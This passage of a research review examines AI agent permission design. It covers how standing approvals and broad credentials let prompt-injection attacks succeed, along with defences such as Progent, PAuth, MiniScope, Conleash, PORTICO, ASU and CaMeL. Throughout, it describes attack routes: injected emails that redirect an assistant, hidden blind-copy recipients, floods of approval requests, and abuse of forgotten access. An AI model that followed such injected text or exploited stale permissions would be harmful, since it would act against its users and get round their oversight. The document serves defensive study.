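|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Assumed by Zhang and colleagues | 0% | 28% | 28 points |
| 40.3% | Yan, every action approved by hand | 10% | 28% | 18 points |
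| 66.8% | Yan, standing rules | 17% | 28% | 11 points |
| 86.4% | Anthropic's paid testers | 22% | 28% | 6 points |

Old approvals make attacks more likely to succeed in every row, but by very different amounts. For a careful user, they remove a safeguard that was working. They have much less effect for a user who would have clicked "allow" anyway, and some of the six-point difference in the last row comes from GPT-4.1's slightly higher attempt rate, not from the approvals.

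The assumption of zero is about right for agents that run unattended. If such an agent asks for approval and nobody answers, the action doesn't happen, so the full 28-point gap applies. These agents also depend most on standing approvals.

### Why people let approvals stand

Many users of coding agents grant standing approvals. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

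Yan's third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "allow" for only 10, so standing permission caused few of the failures in this group. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, 15 ran under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when asked.

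Claude Code's users are mostly developers and Yan excluded people in the software industry, so the two groups are not directly comparable. But interruptions probably explain part of the difference, because "Always allow" is most tempting in the middle of a task. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that without broader permissions "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

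Surveys suggest that many developers don't closely examine what they approve. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

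Wu and colleagues found that developers who carefully review most or all of an agent's code were about as likely as other developers to often approve some type of action without a close look (61% against 67%, a gap that could easily be due to chance). Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, even after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people used agents. Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own habits, and people tend to overestimate how careful they are.

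Records of actual reviews support the same conclusion. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate for these changes rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments on the code. Their approval rate for changes written by humans fell over the same period, so they had not become more lenient in general. However, code reviewers have more time and more to look at than people responding to a permission dialog.

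If standing approvals remove most routine prompts, users might read the remaining ones more carefully. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this possible benefit, but it is plausible because Anthropic's testers refused prompts less often as they saw more of them.

Yan's results don't support this hopeful theory. Participants with standing rules answered an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, and they approved more of the overreaching actions they saw. Some of this is a selection effect, because people who chose "never" got no more prompts of that kind, which left the more permissive participants to answer them. But selection can't explain the whole difference. In the group with rules, 19 of the 31 people who saw a request to add travel insurance approved it. Even if the group's other four members had all seen the request and refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, against 35% in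 the group that decided on every action. The groups are small, and Yan added some participants to the group with rules after random assignment had ended, so the results cast doubt on the theory but don't refute it.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, concludes that every method products now use to reduce the number of approval requests either lets the agent do more without asking or depends on a correctly configured sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach). "Always allow" is one of the methods that let the agent do more without asking.

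Accident reports give a rough idea of the consequences of automatic approval, though they don't cover attacks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, or 28%. This may be only weak evidence that automatic approval makes accidents more likely. If about a quarter of sessions run without checks, as in Claude Code, those sessions would account for about a quarter of the accidents even if they were no more dangerous than the rest. The reports cover more than one product, so this comparison is only approximate.

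A classifier that reviews an agent's actions can still misapply old consent. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. In those cases, the classifier applied an approval from the conversation record, rather than a stored grant, to a new action.

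### Other tests of how long permissions last

No other group seems to have repeated Zhang and colleagues' comparison yet. The closest independent test is *CreepScope* (2026), which replays fixed sequences of actions from 12 workflows under different rules for when a permission ends. The capability an attacker wanted remained available in 100% of the runs with persistent permissions and in none of those with single-step permissions.

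According to the paper, these percentages don't measure how models behave. They follow from the rules, under which a permission stays in place until someone withdraws it. A more useful result is that permissions granted only when the agent needed them left as much unneeded access after their last use as permissions granted at the start of the task, because neither kind was withdrawn. Waiting until the agent asks avoids granting permissions that the task never needs, but it does not end the ones the agent has finished using.

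Hagverdiyev's replay experiment also separates what a model requests from what the system allows. In his small extension of it on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with a broad credential and in none of 24 with a credential limited to the task, while the agents completed 5 and 6 of the user tasks, respectively. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues that the admission step is important, but the experiment varied how broad a permission was, and no permission outlived its task.

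Agents that keep permissions between tasks usually also keep other data, such as notes and memories. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes hostile text that stays in an agent's stored state and takes effect in a later session. Such text could take effect after the user has approved the action it calls for. Zhang and colleagues gave both conditions the same files and other stored data so that only the approvals differed, which means they did not test an attacker who can exploit an agent's memory and its old approvals together.

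## Experiments that restrict permissions, and what restriction costs

Narrower and shorter-lived approvals stopped most of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran. But to offer such approvals, a product has to determine which permissions each task needs. If it gets this wrong, it either leaves permissions that an attacker can use or blocks something the user wanted. Several research groups have built systems that attempt this, and their tests give some idea of the drawbacks.

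### Rules written for each task

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to do whatever Alice's message "TODOs for the week" says. AgentDojo's tool filter fails on open-ended requests like this. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use this example to explain a system that writes rules for the task and revises them along the way:

1. Before the assistant reads any mail, a language model turns the user's request into a policy, which is a list of rules about the tools the assistant may call and the values it may give them. The first policy allows only a search for Alice's message. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.
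2. Alice's message asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's own Slack account. The model proposes a new policy that adds tools for reading mail and posting to Slack.
3. A solver, which is a program that settles questions of logic exactly, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. If it does, the change is an expansion and needs approval. If it doesn't, the change takes effect at once, as when the assistant learns the user's Slack name and the model limits posts to that name.
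4. One of the recent emails tells the assistant to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model into proposing a rule for sending mail, the solver flags an expansion, and whoever approves expansions can refuse.

A new policy takes effect without approval only if the current policy already allows every call that the new one allows. Without approval, the set of allowed calls can therefore shrink but not grow, regardless of what the model has read.

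Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies. A fixed rule also let the agent use non-sensitive read-only tools in every task.

| How Progent handled changes to the policy | ASR |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| It kept the first policy for the whole task | 2.5% |
| It accepted every change, including expansions | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

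Nearly all of the drop came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it had seen any untrusted text. The 1.0% measures how rarely injected text led GPT-4o to write a harmful rule. It isn't evidence for the solver, because in that setting Progent accepted every expansion the solver flagged. The 0% largely follows from the test's assumption that the reviewer would always reject a rule that added an attacker's address, and Yan's participants were less careful than that.

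Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. Only 6% of policy changes expanded the policy, but freezing the first policy reduced the number of completed tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the ASR from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and rules that the researchers wrote by hand stopped these too. Progent also reduced the ASR for Claude Sonnet 4, which was already fairly resistant, from 6.8% to 0.5%.

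A second system, PAuth, checks the exact values in each call against the user's request. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that an OAuth scope can let an agent transfer money but cannot specify a transfer of $100 to Bob. Under PAuth, the user signs the text of the request, and the agent passes it to every service involved. A language model at each service translates the text into a short program, and ordinary software then uses the program to work out which calls the service should receive.

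In one example, the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can pass it to Chase but can't alter it. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user first. The agent keeps no permissions after the task ends.

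For an email assistant, this works well when the user names the recipient. If the user asks to email the third address in a contacts file, the mail service can't predict the address and has to prompt the user. The agent can avoid the prompt by looking up the address and offering the user a rewritten request with the address highlighted. The user has to check that address, because an agent steered by an attacker could insert the attacker's address. Similarly, a service can't predict the text of a reply the model composes, so an assistant that drafts mail would presumably have to prompt the user about every message.

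Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks. With the original wording, 71 tasks ran without a question to the user. After the researchers filled in missing details in the other 29, all 100 did. PAuth blocked all 634 wrong calls, but "blocked" here means that the service asks the user, who can still approve the attack. The researchers wrote the wrong calls themselves and did not attack a live agent, so the study has no attack success rate to compare with Progent's. The translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending on the model. PAuth also reduces privacy, because every service involved sees the text of the user's request.

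### Permissions that cover a group of actions

Phones handle permissions more coarsely, sorting many functions into a few groups, such as location or contacts, and asking the user to approve a group when an app first needs it. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to agents, using the scopes that providers already define for OAuth.

MiniScope uses each provider's documentation to list the functions that each permission scope opens. It places one scope above another in a hierarchy if the first opens everything the second does and more. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope looks for a set of scopes that covers every step, adding up the number of functions each scope opens and choosing the set with the lowest total. It then prompts the user about any scope in that set that the agent doesn't have yet. The user can refuse, allow it once, allow it for the session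 or always allow it. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials and gives the agent only a session token.

Zhu and colleagues describe an assistant that has to answer an email about an event. Its first plan is to find and read the message, so MiniScope asks for read-only access. The message contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The assistant adds this to its plan, and MiniScope asks for full access, including deletion. In the example, the user refuses and the task stops. But the assistant needed permission to send the reply anyway, so a real user would expect a request at this point and would have to notice that it also covers deletion.

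Zhu and colleagues measured the size of the permissions, the delay and the number of questions users were asked, but not the attack success rate. MiniScope added 1 to 6% to the time an agent took, not counting the time a user needs to answer. They also applied it to connectors, the add-ons through which ChatGPT and Claude reach other services. Six of the nine connectors they list requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for instance, requested scopes that give access to 50 functions, including changing and deleting mail, although its advertised read-only tools needed 32. The companies may have changed these settings since December 2025.

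Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, keep the "always allow" button but narrow what it covers. Their system, Conleash, describes each call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive and what the call does to it. Conleash turns a user's answer to a question into a rule that limits each of these four properties. A later call runs without a question only if it stays within all four limits.

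For example, suppose an assistant needs to look up prices to answer a customer, and the user allows it to search the sales folder. If the assistant later tries to search the user's whole home directory, Conleash prompts the user again because the search exceeds the limit on where data can come from. The user can also set bans that no approval overrides, such as a ban on sending files from outside the project to external recipients. If the assistant compresses a private file and tries to email the archive, the ban still applies because Conleash copies the file's "sensitive" label to the archive.

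In a test on 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, Conleash let 98.3% of harmless calls run without asking the user and caught 99.4% of calls that went beyond what the user had allowed. Its reasoning added 8.2 milliseconds per step, probably not counting the time taken by the language model that translates calls into the four properties. In 50 sessions with real agents, it caught 278 of 291 calls that crossed a limit.

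Li and colleagues also had 16 people try Conleash, and 15 preferred it to the ordinary dialog. They granted its limited "always allow" permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones in the ordinary dialog. This is convenient, but it means people granted more standing permissions, though each was narrower. Whether this made them safer depends on how much the narrower permissions cover. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, attacks still succeeded at rates of up to 11.6% when approvals covered a whole domain or folder.

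### Permissions that end with the subtask

Conleash limits what an old approval covers, but it doesn't withdraw the approval when the work is done. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) introduces PORTICO, a system that does this for coding agents. Someone first writes a contract for the task, listing what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, which events end each permission, and what the agent may never do.

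One of these tasks adds a timeout setting to a program. The agent starts with access to one source file and its tests. When it finds that a second file needs a change, it requests that file, and PORTICO grants access because the contract allows it. As soon as the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws access to the second file and removes it from the options shown to the model. Reopening the file then requires a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval, and not just a request from the agent.

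A contract for an email assistant could work the same way. It might let the assistant delete newsletters during a clean-up that ends when the newsletter folder is empty. If a hostile message arrived the next morning, the assistant would no longer have a deletion tool for the attacker to exploit.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse a permission after its subtask had ended, and the other version allowed all 10. In a separate check of outdated write permissions, PORTICO blocked all 6 forbidden writes and the other version allowed all 6. Like the percentages in *CreepScope*, these results follow almost directly from the rules. The more useful finding is that PORTICO completed the same tasks as the other version despite withdrawing permissions early, though the tests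 were small and used contracts that suited the tasks.

Another of Santos-Grueiro's comparisons is relevant to whether broad permissions make a model easier to steer. PORTICO normally shows the model only the actions it may use at that moment. When Santos-Grueiro showed it every action but enforced the same limits, the number of blocked proposals rose from 67 to 84, and still no forbidden action ran. The work on added servers lacks a similar experiment, in which the model would see extra tools whose calls always fail. The rise suggests that a model shown more actions proposes more forbidden ones. However, the comparison covered only four episodes, and some of the rise may have occurred simply because the full list contains more forbidden actions to propose. The comparison also counted all blocked proposals, not only those an attacker wanted.

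### Approvals that show the real action

Progent, PAuth, MiniScope and Conleash can all ask the user to approve an action, but this doesn't protect the user if the request misdescribes the action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent has been hijacked and adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. If the agent writes the approval request itself, it can describe the rest of the email accurately and leave out the extra recipient.

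In the ASU system, a gateway on a separate machine, rather than the agent, describes the agent's call to the user. The gateway intercepts the call, converts it into a standard description of its effects, and writes the approval card from that description. It labels any explanation from the agent as untrusted. If the user approves, their phone signs a code computed from the description. The gateway then runs the stored call once, so the agent can't swap in another call or use the approval twice.

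Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 current language models as approvers of the email with the blind copy. All 15 approved it when shown the agent's own description and refused it when shown the gateway's card. Over a wider set of attacks, the share that the models caught rose from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. When a simulated approver compared the card with the task, false descriptions succeeded 3% of the time, down from 54%.

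No people took part in any of these tests. A language model reads every line of the fiftieth approval card as closely as the first, whereas Anthropic's paid testers refused less and less often as the number of prompts grew. Kodathala and colleagues' own results point to the same weakness, since an agent that flooded the approver with requests still succeeded 45 to 60% of the time against a simulated person. In their tests, moving the approval to a second device added no measurable protection, as long as trusted software on the first device wrote the card.

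Existing products often don't even ensure that an agent takes the same action the user approved. Kodathala and colleagues could test this in eight agent frameworks, and four of them allowed the action to change after the user had approved it.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues took another approach in a 2025 system called CaMeL. Shi and colleagues explain that it derives the order of steps and the movement of data from the user's request alone, so untrusted text can't change them. It uses two separate language models. If a user asked an email assistant to send the agenda to the address in Anna's last message, the first model would read only that request and plan to find the message, extract the address and send the agenda. The second model would read Anna's message to extract the address, but it would have no tools.

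An instruction hidden in the message therefore cannot add a step to the plan, but it can still supply a false address. To guard against this, CaMeL has a second layer of rules, which Sharma and colleagues describe as limits on how data from untrusted sources may reach sensitive actions. They class these as general security rules that an organisation sets in advance, whereas PAuth checks a particular request, and they argue that a service could use both.

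Shi and colleagues say CaMeL's main disadvantages are that developers have to rebuild the agent around it and that the agent becomes less useful. They developed a competing system, but the loss of usefulness is easy to understand, because an assistant told to do whatever Alice's message says can't plan the task without letting that message influence the plan.

### What each system narrows

| System | What it narrows | Who writes the policy | Attacks that remain possible |
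|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Both breadth and persistence | A language model, plus any fixed rules the owner adds | Misuse of calls the task needs, and expansions that a careless approver accepts |
| PAuth | Both | A language model at each service, from the user's signed request | A false value in a rewritten request, or a wrong call that the user approves |
| MiniScope | Breadth, and persistence unless the user chooses "always allow" | Software, from the provider's scopes | Any action within a granted scope |
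| Conleash | Breadth | The user, by answering questions and setting bans | Actions within the limits of an old approval |
| PORTICO | Both | Whoever writes the task's contract | Misuse before the subtask ends |
| ASU | Both, for actions that need approval | Whoever decides which actions need approval | Floods of requests, and actions that need no approval |
| CaMeL | Breadth, by limiting what untrusted text can influence | A language model plans the steps, and an organisation sets the rules for data | False data supplied to a planned step |

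### Policies that are wrong

A policy protects the user only if it matches the task, and in Progent and PAuth a language model decides what the task needs. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because policies written by hand tend to contain errors, and because hostile text in a tool's output may lead the model to loosen the policy during an update. Progent's solver addresses the second problem only if owners refuse policy expansions or review them properly. The problem remains when every expansion is accepted, as in most of the tests by Shi and colleagues.

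Zhu and colleagues asked five language models to choose the smallest set of OAuth scopes for a plan and compared the answers with MiniScope's. The proprietary models found the smallest set 70 to 83% of the time and the open ones 20 to 34%. The mistakes are understandable. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 functions can be authorised by more than one scope, and a scope's name doesn't always show how much access it gives. When a plan involved several services, the scopes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose gave access to about 1.5 times as many functions as necessary.

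Sharma and colleagues reply that errors in PAuth are mostly harmless. Any call that no rule covers triggers a question, so a wrong translation usually leads to an unnecessary question. An attack would get through only if the mistaken rule happened to match the attacker's amount and recipient. This argument works well for payments, where the exact values matter. It would not apply to MiniScope, because a scope that is too broad permits whole functions, whatever values the attacker supplies.

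The alternative is to have a person write the policy. Hagverdiyev did so in his replay experiment, and neither the model nor the software could extend the permissions he had set. Someone also has to prepare PORTICO's explicit contracts. Both approaches produced perfect or near-perfect blocking, but neither result shows how often a busy company would write the right policy for thousands of different tasks.

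### How many questions remain

When a system asks for permission too often, people start approving requests without reading them, which can undo the protection the prompts were meant to provide. The published rates are hard to compare because each study counted something different.

| System | How often the user would face a question |
|---|---|
| Progent | 6% of policy changes |
| PAuth | 29% of tasks as originally worded |
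| MiniScope | 18 to 60% of requests, in a simulation of three months of Gmail use |
| Conleash | 1.7% of harmless calls |

Tests on real sessions suggest that Conleash could interrupt users often, although it appears to be the least intrusive approach. Across 50 sessions containing 1,435 calls, it caught 278 that crossed a limit. If each had led to a question, the user would have faced an average of five or six per session, or about one for every five calls. Many would have concerned legitimate work that had moved to a new folder or recipient.

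How often MiniScope asks for permission depends mostly on the user. A simulated user who always chose "always allow" was asked only the first few questions, but the permissions it granted never expire. Zhu and colleagues also had a language model play a security-conscious user. It answered about a quarter as many questions with MiniScope as with a system that asks about each function separately. The other simulated users followed fixed rules, such as choosing "always allow" only for read-only permissions. No real people took part, so the rates are rough estimates of what people would do.

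Designers can also ask approvers better questions. In Kodathala and colleagues' test, the share of attacks that approvers caught rose from 30% to 98%, which suggests that the content of an approval prompt matters a great deal, at least when the approver is paying attention. Repeating the test with tired people would be more useful than improving the rules again.

### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

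The 29 tasks that PAuth could not run without asking the user a question were ordinary requests, such as adding a new colleague to "the necessary channels" on Slack. People give instructions like this because they want the assistant to work out the details, but with tight permissions they have to do that themselves.

Sharma and colleagues see this partly as an advantage because it encourages an agent to avoid interruptions by settling the details before presenting a complete request. In the Slack example, the user would approve a request that names the colleague and the two channels. This is less work than approving every call, since 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five. But it is more work than giving the agent a broad permission and leaving it alone, which is the alternative these systems have to compete with.

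Progent can change an agent's permissions during a task, but this brings back the risk that injected text will add one. If Progent refuses every expansion, it removes that risk, but the assistant can't finish Alice's to-do list. If it accepts every expansion, the assistant finishes the list, but its safety depends on a language model's judgement about untrusted text. Whether to allow expansions should therefore depend on the agent's work. An agent that pays invoices in a fixed format would rarely need new permissions, while a general assistant would often get stuck without them.

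### Harm within the permitted scope

Under all of these systems, an attacker can still use whatever permissions the task requires. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope, giving the example of text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product. They also removed two attacks of this kind from AgentDojo before testing, arguing that someone who controls the information about a hotel can mislead a person just as easily. This is a reasonable limit on Progent's scope, but it means the 1.0% figure excludes attacks that a user would still care about.

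Restricting an agent's tools also doesn't stop it from writing false or harmful text. An assistant that may only read and summarise mail can still give its owner a summary that leaves out an urgent warning or includes a fraudulent phone number. Progent checks tool calls but not what the agent writes to its user. Its fixed rule for read-only tools has a related weakness, because reading alone can expose sensitive data. The network agents in Shayoni and colleagues' test kept reading sensitive records after an allowlist had stopped them from changing anything.

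More specific rules can reduce what an agent is permitted to do. Zhu and colleagues suggest limiting a Slack permission to one channel or person, but they leave this optional because it would mean more questions. Combining systems may help more, since CaMeL's data rules and PAuth's check of each request address different weaknesses.

Credential theft also bypasses any rule that only the agent's own software enforces. MiniScope reduces this risk by keeping the real credentials out of the agent's reach. Hagverdiyev tested tokens tied to a secret key in eight prepared cases, including a stolen token without its key and a replayed request. The service handled all eight correctly. The tests covered only one implementation, but they address a kind of attack that the other evaluations mostly leave out.

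### Attackers who know the defence

Only Progent's evaluation includes attacks that target the defence and adjust to it. Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of injected text that urged the policy writer to allow the attacker's tools, and an automated method that searches for effective wording. Progent accepted every expansion during these tests, so a successful deception would have taken effect at once, yet the ASR rose only slightly. This evidence is good but limited, because Nasr and colleagues' stronger searches broke defences that had looked just as good, and nobody outside the project seems to have made a comparable effort against Progent.

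ASU was tested against twelve attacks that its developers designed specifically for approval systems, including hidden recipients and large payments split into small ones. The developers scripted these attacks in advance, so the attacks did not adapt after failing. PAuth was tested on scripted calls and Conleash on recorded calls. PORTICO's main comparison tested the reuse of expired permissions, and MiniScope's evaluation had no attacker.

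The lack of adaptive attacks matters less for fixed rules than for trained models or filters. No wording will make Chase accept $301 when the signed balance implies $300, and an instruction in Anna's message can't add a step to a plan that CaMeL has already made. An attacker who understands such a system would instead look for a harmful action that the rules permit, try to get a false value into the request the user signs, or send so many approval requests that the user gives in. A realistic test would let attackers choose among these methods and have real people answer the approval requests.

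## Inventories and surveys of agents in companies

In all the experiments so far, researchers chose the agents' permissions. Security firms have studied what permissions agents hold in real companies by examining their customers' systems and surveying the people who run them. Most of these firms sell tools for controlling access, so alarming results are good for their business. One of them, Teleport, has also compared how often incidents occurred at companies that gave agents broad permissions and at companies that gave them narrow ones.

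### Agents that nobody switched off

Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180. These idle agents still had their credentials and connections. Of all the agents examined, 19% used keys or tokens that never expire.

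Some idle agents are only between scheduled monthly or quarterly runs, but this can't explain most of the 76%. An agent that runs every 90 days has been idle for more than 60 days only a third of the time. Even if every agent in the sample ran quarterly, on dates spread evenly over the year, only about 33% would look idle at any moment. The 180-day figure doesn't include quarterly agents unless they have stopped working.

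An idle agent doesn't read email or web pages, so an outsider can't steer it by indirect injection. But an attacker can still steal its credentials, and about a quarter of the idle agents would start if they received an unsigned request from outside the company. Among all the agents, 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger, slightly below the share for idle agents, so busy agents were probably less likely to have one.

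Arrakis also found at least one "exposure" in 82% of agents. This figure is a poor measure of how broad or lasting agents' permissions are, because most of the exposed agents shared one problem, a sensitive connection without verified protection against data leaks. About 70% of all agents had a sensitive connection, and 99.4% of those agents lacked verified protection.

Companies keep machine credentials for a long time partly because replacing them can break the accounts that use them. In a survey of over 500 security professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 92% of organisations did not replace machine credentials every 90 days because they feared this, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*.

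### Agents with an employee's access

Nudge Security, which sells software for finding and managing employees' AI tools, found that agents often use the credentials of the person who built them. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* describes a sales manager who builds an agent inside a customer database. The agent can access whatever the manager can, and may keep that access after the manager changes jobs. Employees' OAuth grants to AI tools also stay in force until someone revokes them. Attackers used stolen grants of this kind in the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach.

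Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. Nudge Security (2026) said in an earlier edition that its figures come from observing customers' systems, not from surveys, so they do not depend on people remembering what they have installed. However, companies that buy software for finding hidden AI tools may not be typical.

*Who owns AI agent access?* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, which gives a rough idea of how common borrowed access is. In the survey, 31% of organisations let agents operate under a human user's identity, 43% used a shared service account, and 36% gave the agent its own identity. Many organisations did more than one of these.

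An agent that borrows an employee's access is riskier if the employee has far more access than the job requires. Oso and Cyera, two companies that sell access and data security products, studied 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days. Their headline figure is that 96% of permissions go unused, but they describe it differently. In Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), it is the share of granted permissions that workers did not use. In the text of Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), it is the share of workers who never open most of the applications they have access to, and the other 4% of workers use 17% of their permissions.

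These descriptions are not equivalent. If 4% of workers are active and they use 17% of an average set of permissions, the share of all permissions in use is 0.04 × 0.17, or about 0.7%. For that share to be 4%, the active workers would have to hold about 24% of all permissions. That is possible if a few busy applications account for many of the permissions, but neither company explains how to reconcile the figures.

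Workers may still need permissions they haven't used for 90 days. An accountant may close the books once a year, and an engineer may need emergency access even less often. But Oso also understates the excess access, because it counts a permission as fully used even when a worker who can read 1,000 documents reads only one. Workers opened only 9% of the individual sensitive records they could reach.

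All of these permissions belong to people, and the researchers did not measure what agents do with them. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the most careful models used a stronger tool than necessary in less than 10% of cases. So the companies' joint announcement, Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), overstates what agents do when nobody is attacking them by predicting that they "will exercise every capability available to them". But an attacker who steers an agent can look for the permissions that its owner forgot about.

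### What public MCP servers offer

An agent's permissions also depend on the tools that developers make available. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected 1,360 MCP servers with 12,230 tools from three public listings. They looked for tools that bring in text from outside, read private data or send data out. These three abilities make up Willison's lethal trifecta.

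A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions, and three reviewers checked its work. The researchers then ran the candidates in a real agent to see whether they worked as described. From their descriptions, 5,666 tools seemed risky, but the tests confirmed only 1,062, or 8.7% of all the tools. The true share may be higher, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers had trouble getting, and others were too costly to set up or didn't run reliably.

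In total, 370 servers (27.2%) had at least one of these tools, but only two had all three capabilities. The danger therefore comes mostly from connecting several servers to one agent. The published counts imply that a user who connected five of these servers at random would have about a 4% chance of getting all three capabilities, rising to about 21% with ten servers. Users don't choose at random, though, and someone who wants help with email, files and web research may have all three after connecting three servers.

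Most of these risky capabilities are the tools' intended functions, such as a mail server's ability to send mail, so counts of risky tools depend heavily on the definition of risk. Straiker, a company that sells security for agents, classified 28.6% of 130,667 tools as high risk, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Straiker Report Highlights Security Risks Across Enterprise AI Agents*. That is more than three times the share that Zhao, Hou and colleagues confirmed.

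Zhao, Hou and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could exploit such combinations. They built ten chains of three tools and attacked each one ten times, using a coding application set to run every action automatically. Nine of the ten chains leaked private data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded.

They then tried one chain with several models in five applications. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the data in 53 of 75. All three models had the same tools, so an inventory would have listed them as equally exposed.

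The main limitation of every inventory described above is that it counts permissions an attacker could use, not attacks that took place. Arrakis found that 19% of agents had keys that never expire, but it did not find that anyone had stolen them. To connect exposure with harm, researchers have to compare incidents at companies with more exposure and companies with less.

### Teleport's comparison

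Teleport sells software that controls access to companies' computing infrastructure. In December 2025, it had a market research firm interview 205 infrastructure security leaders by telephone. *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) reports that 35% of them had confirmed an AI-related incident and another 24% suspected one. It also compares the incident rates of different groups.

| Comparison | Group with more incidents | Group with fewer incidents |
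|---|---|---|
| AI system's access | Over-privileged: 76% | Least privilege: 17% |
| Passwords, API keys and long-lived tokens | High reliance: 67% | Low reliance: 47% |
| Confidence in the AI deployment | Confident: 72% | Neutral or not confident: 33% |
| Industry (highest and lowest) | Financial services: 84% | Media and entertainment: 36% |

The claim that over-privileged AI leads to 4.5 times as many incidents comes from the first row. The gap is large, but Teleport did not publish the questionnaire or the sizes of the two groups, and its report doesn't define "incident".

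The rates probably include incidents that respondents only suspected. Teleport labels the industry figures that way, and the confidence figures are consistent with this. Teleport found that 67% of respondents were confident in their deployment. If 72% of them and 33% of the rest had an incident, the overall rate would be 59%, which matches the combined total for confirmed and suspected incidents.

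An AI-related incident also does not have to involve an attacker. Respondents most feared an AI system that confidently applies a wrong configuration. The survey's definition of "AI in infrastructure" covers incident detection, compliance automation and chat tools as well as agents. Some of the incidents may therefore have been accidents caused by software other than agents.

The meaning of "over-privileged" is also uncertain. Teleport describes this group as organisations whose AI systems have more access than they need, but the only question it reports about breadth of access is whether AI systems get more access than a person doing the same job. Of the respondents, 51% said slightly more and 19% said significantly more.

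If Teleport formed its groups from this question, it did not measure least privilege. A monitoring system may need to read the logs of every server, even though no employee does. An agent that inherits an employee's account would count as having appropriate access, even if the employee never uses most of that access. Many of the agents Nudge describes would therefore fall into the safer group.

### Shares of organisations, not numbers of incidents

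Teleport's survey compares the share of organisations that had any security incident, so a company with one incident counts the same as a company with fifty. It therefore doesn't support the claim in Teleport's press release (2026) that companies with over-privileged AI experience "4.5x more security incidents". Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* more accurately describes these companies as about 4.5 times more likely to have security problems.

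Without incident counts, nobody can tell whether the ratio of incidents is higher or lower than 4.5. If incidents happen independently and at the same average rate in every organisation within a group, the average must be 0.19 incidents per organisation for 17% of organisations to have at least one. It must be 1.43, or 7.7 times as many, for 76% to have at least one. But if a few organisations in the least-privilege group had dozens of incidents each, that group could have had more incidents in total.

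### How uncertain the figure is

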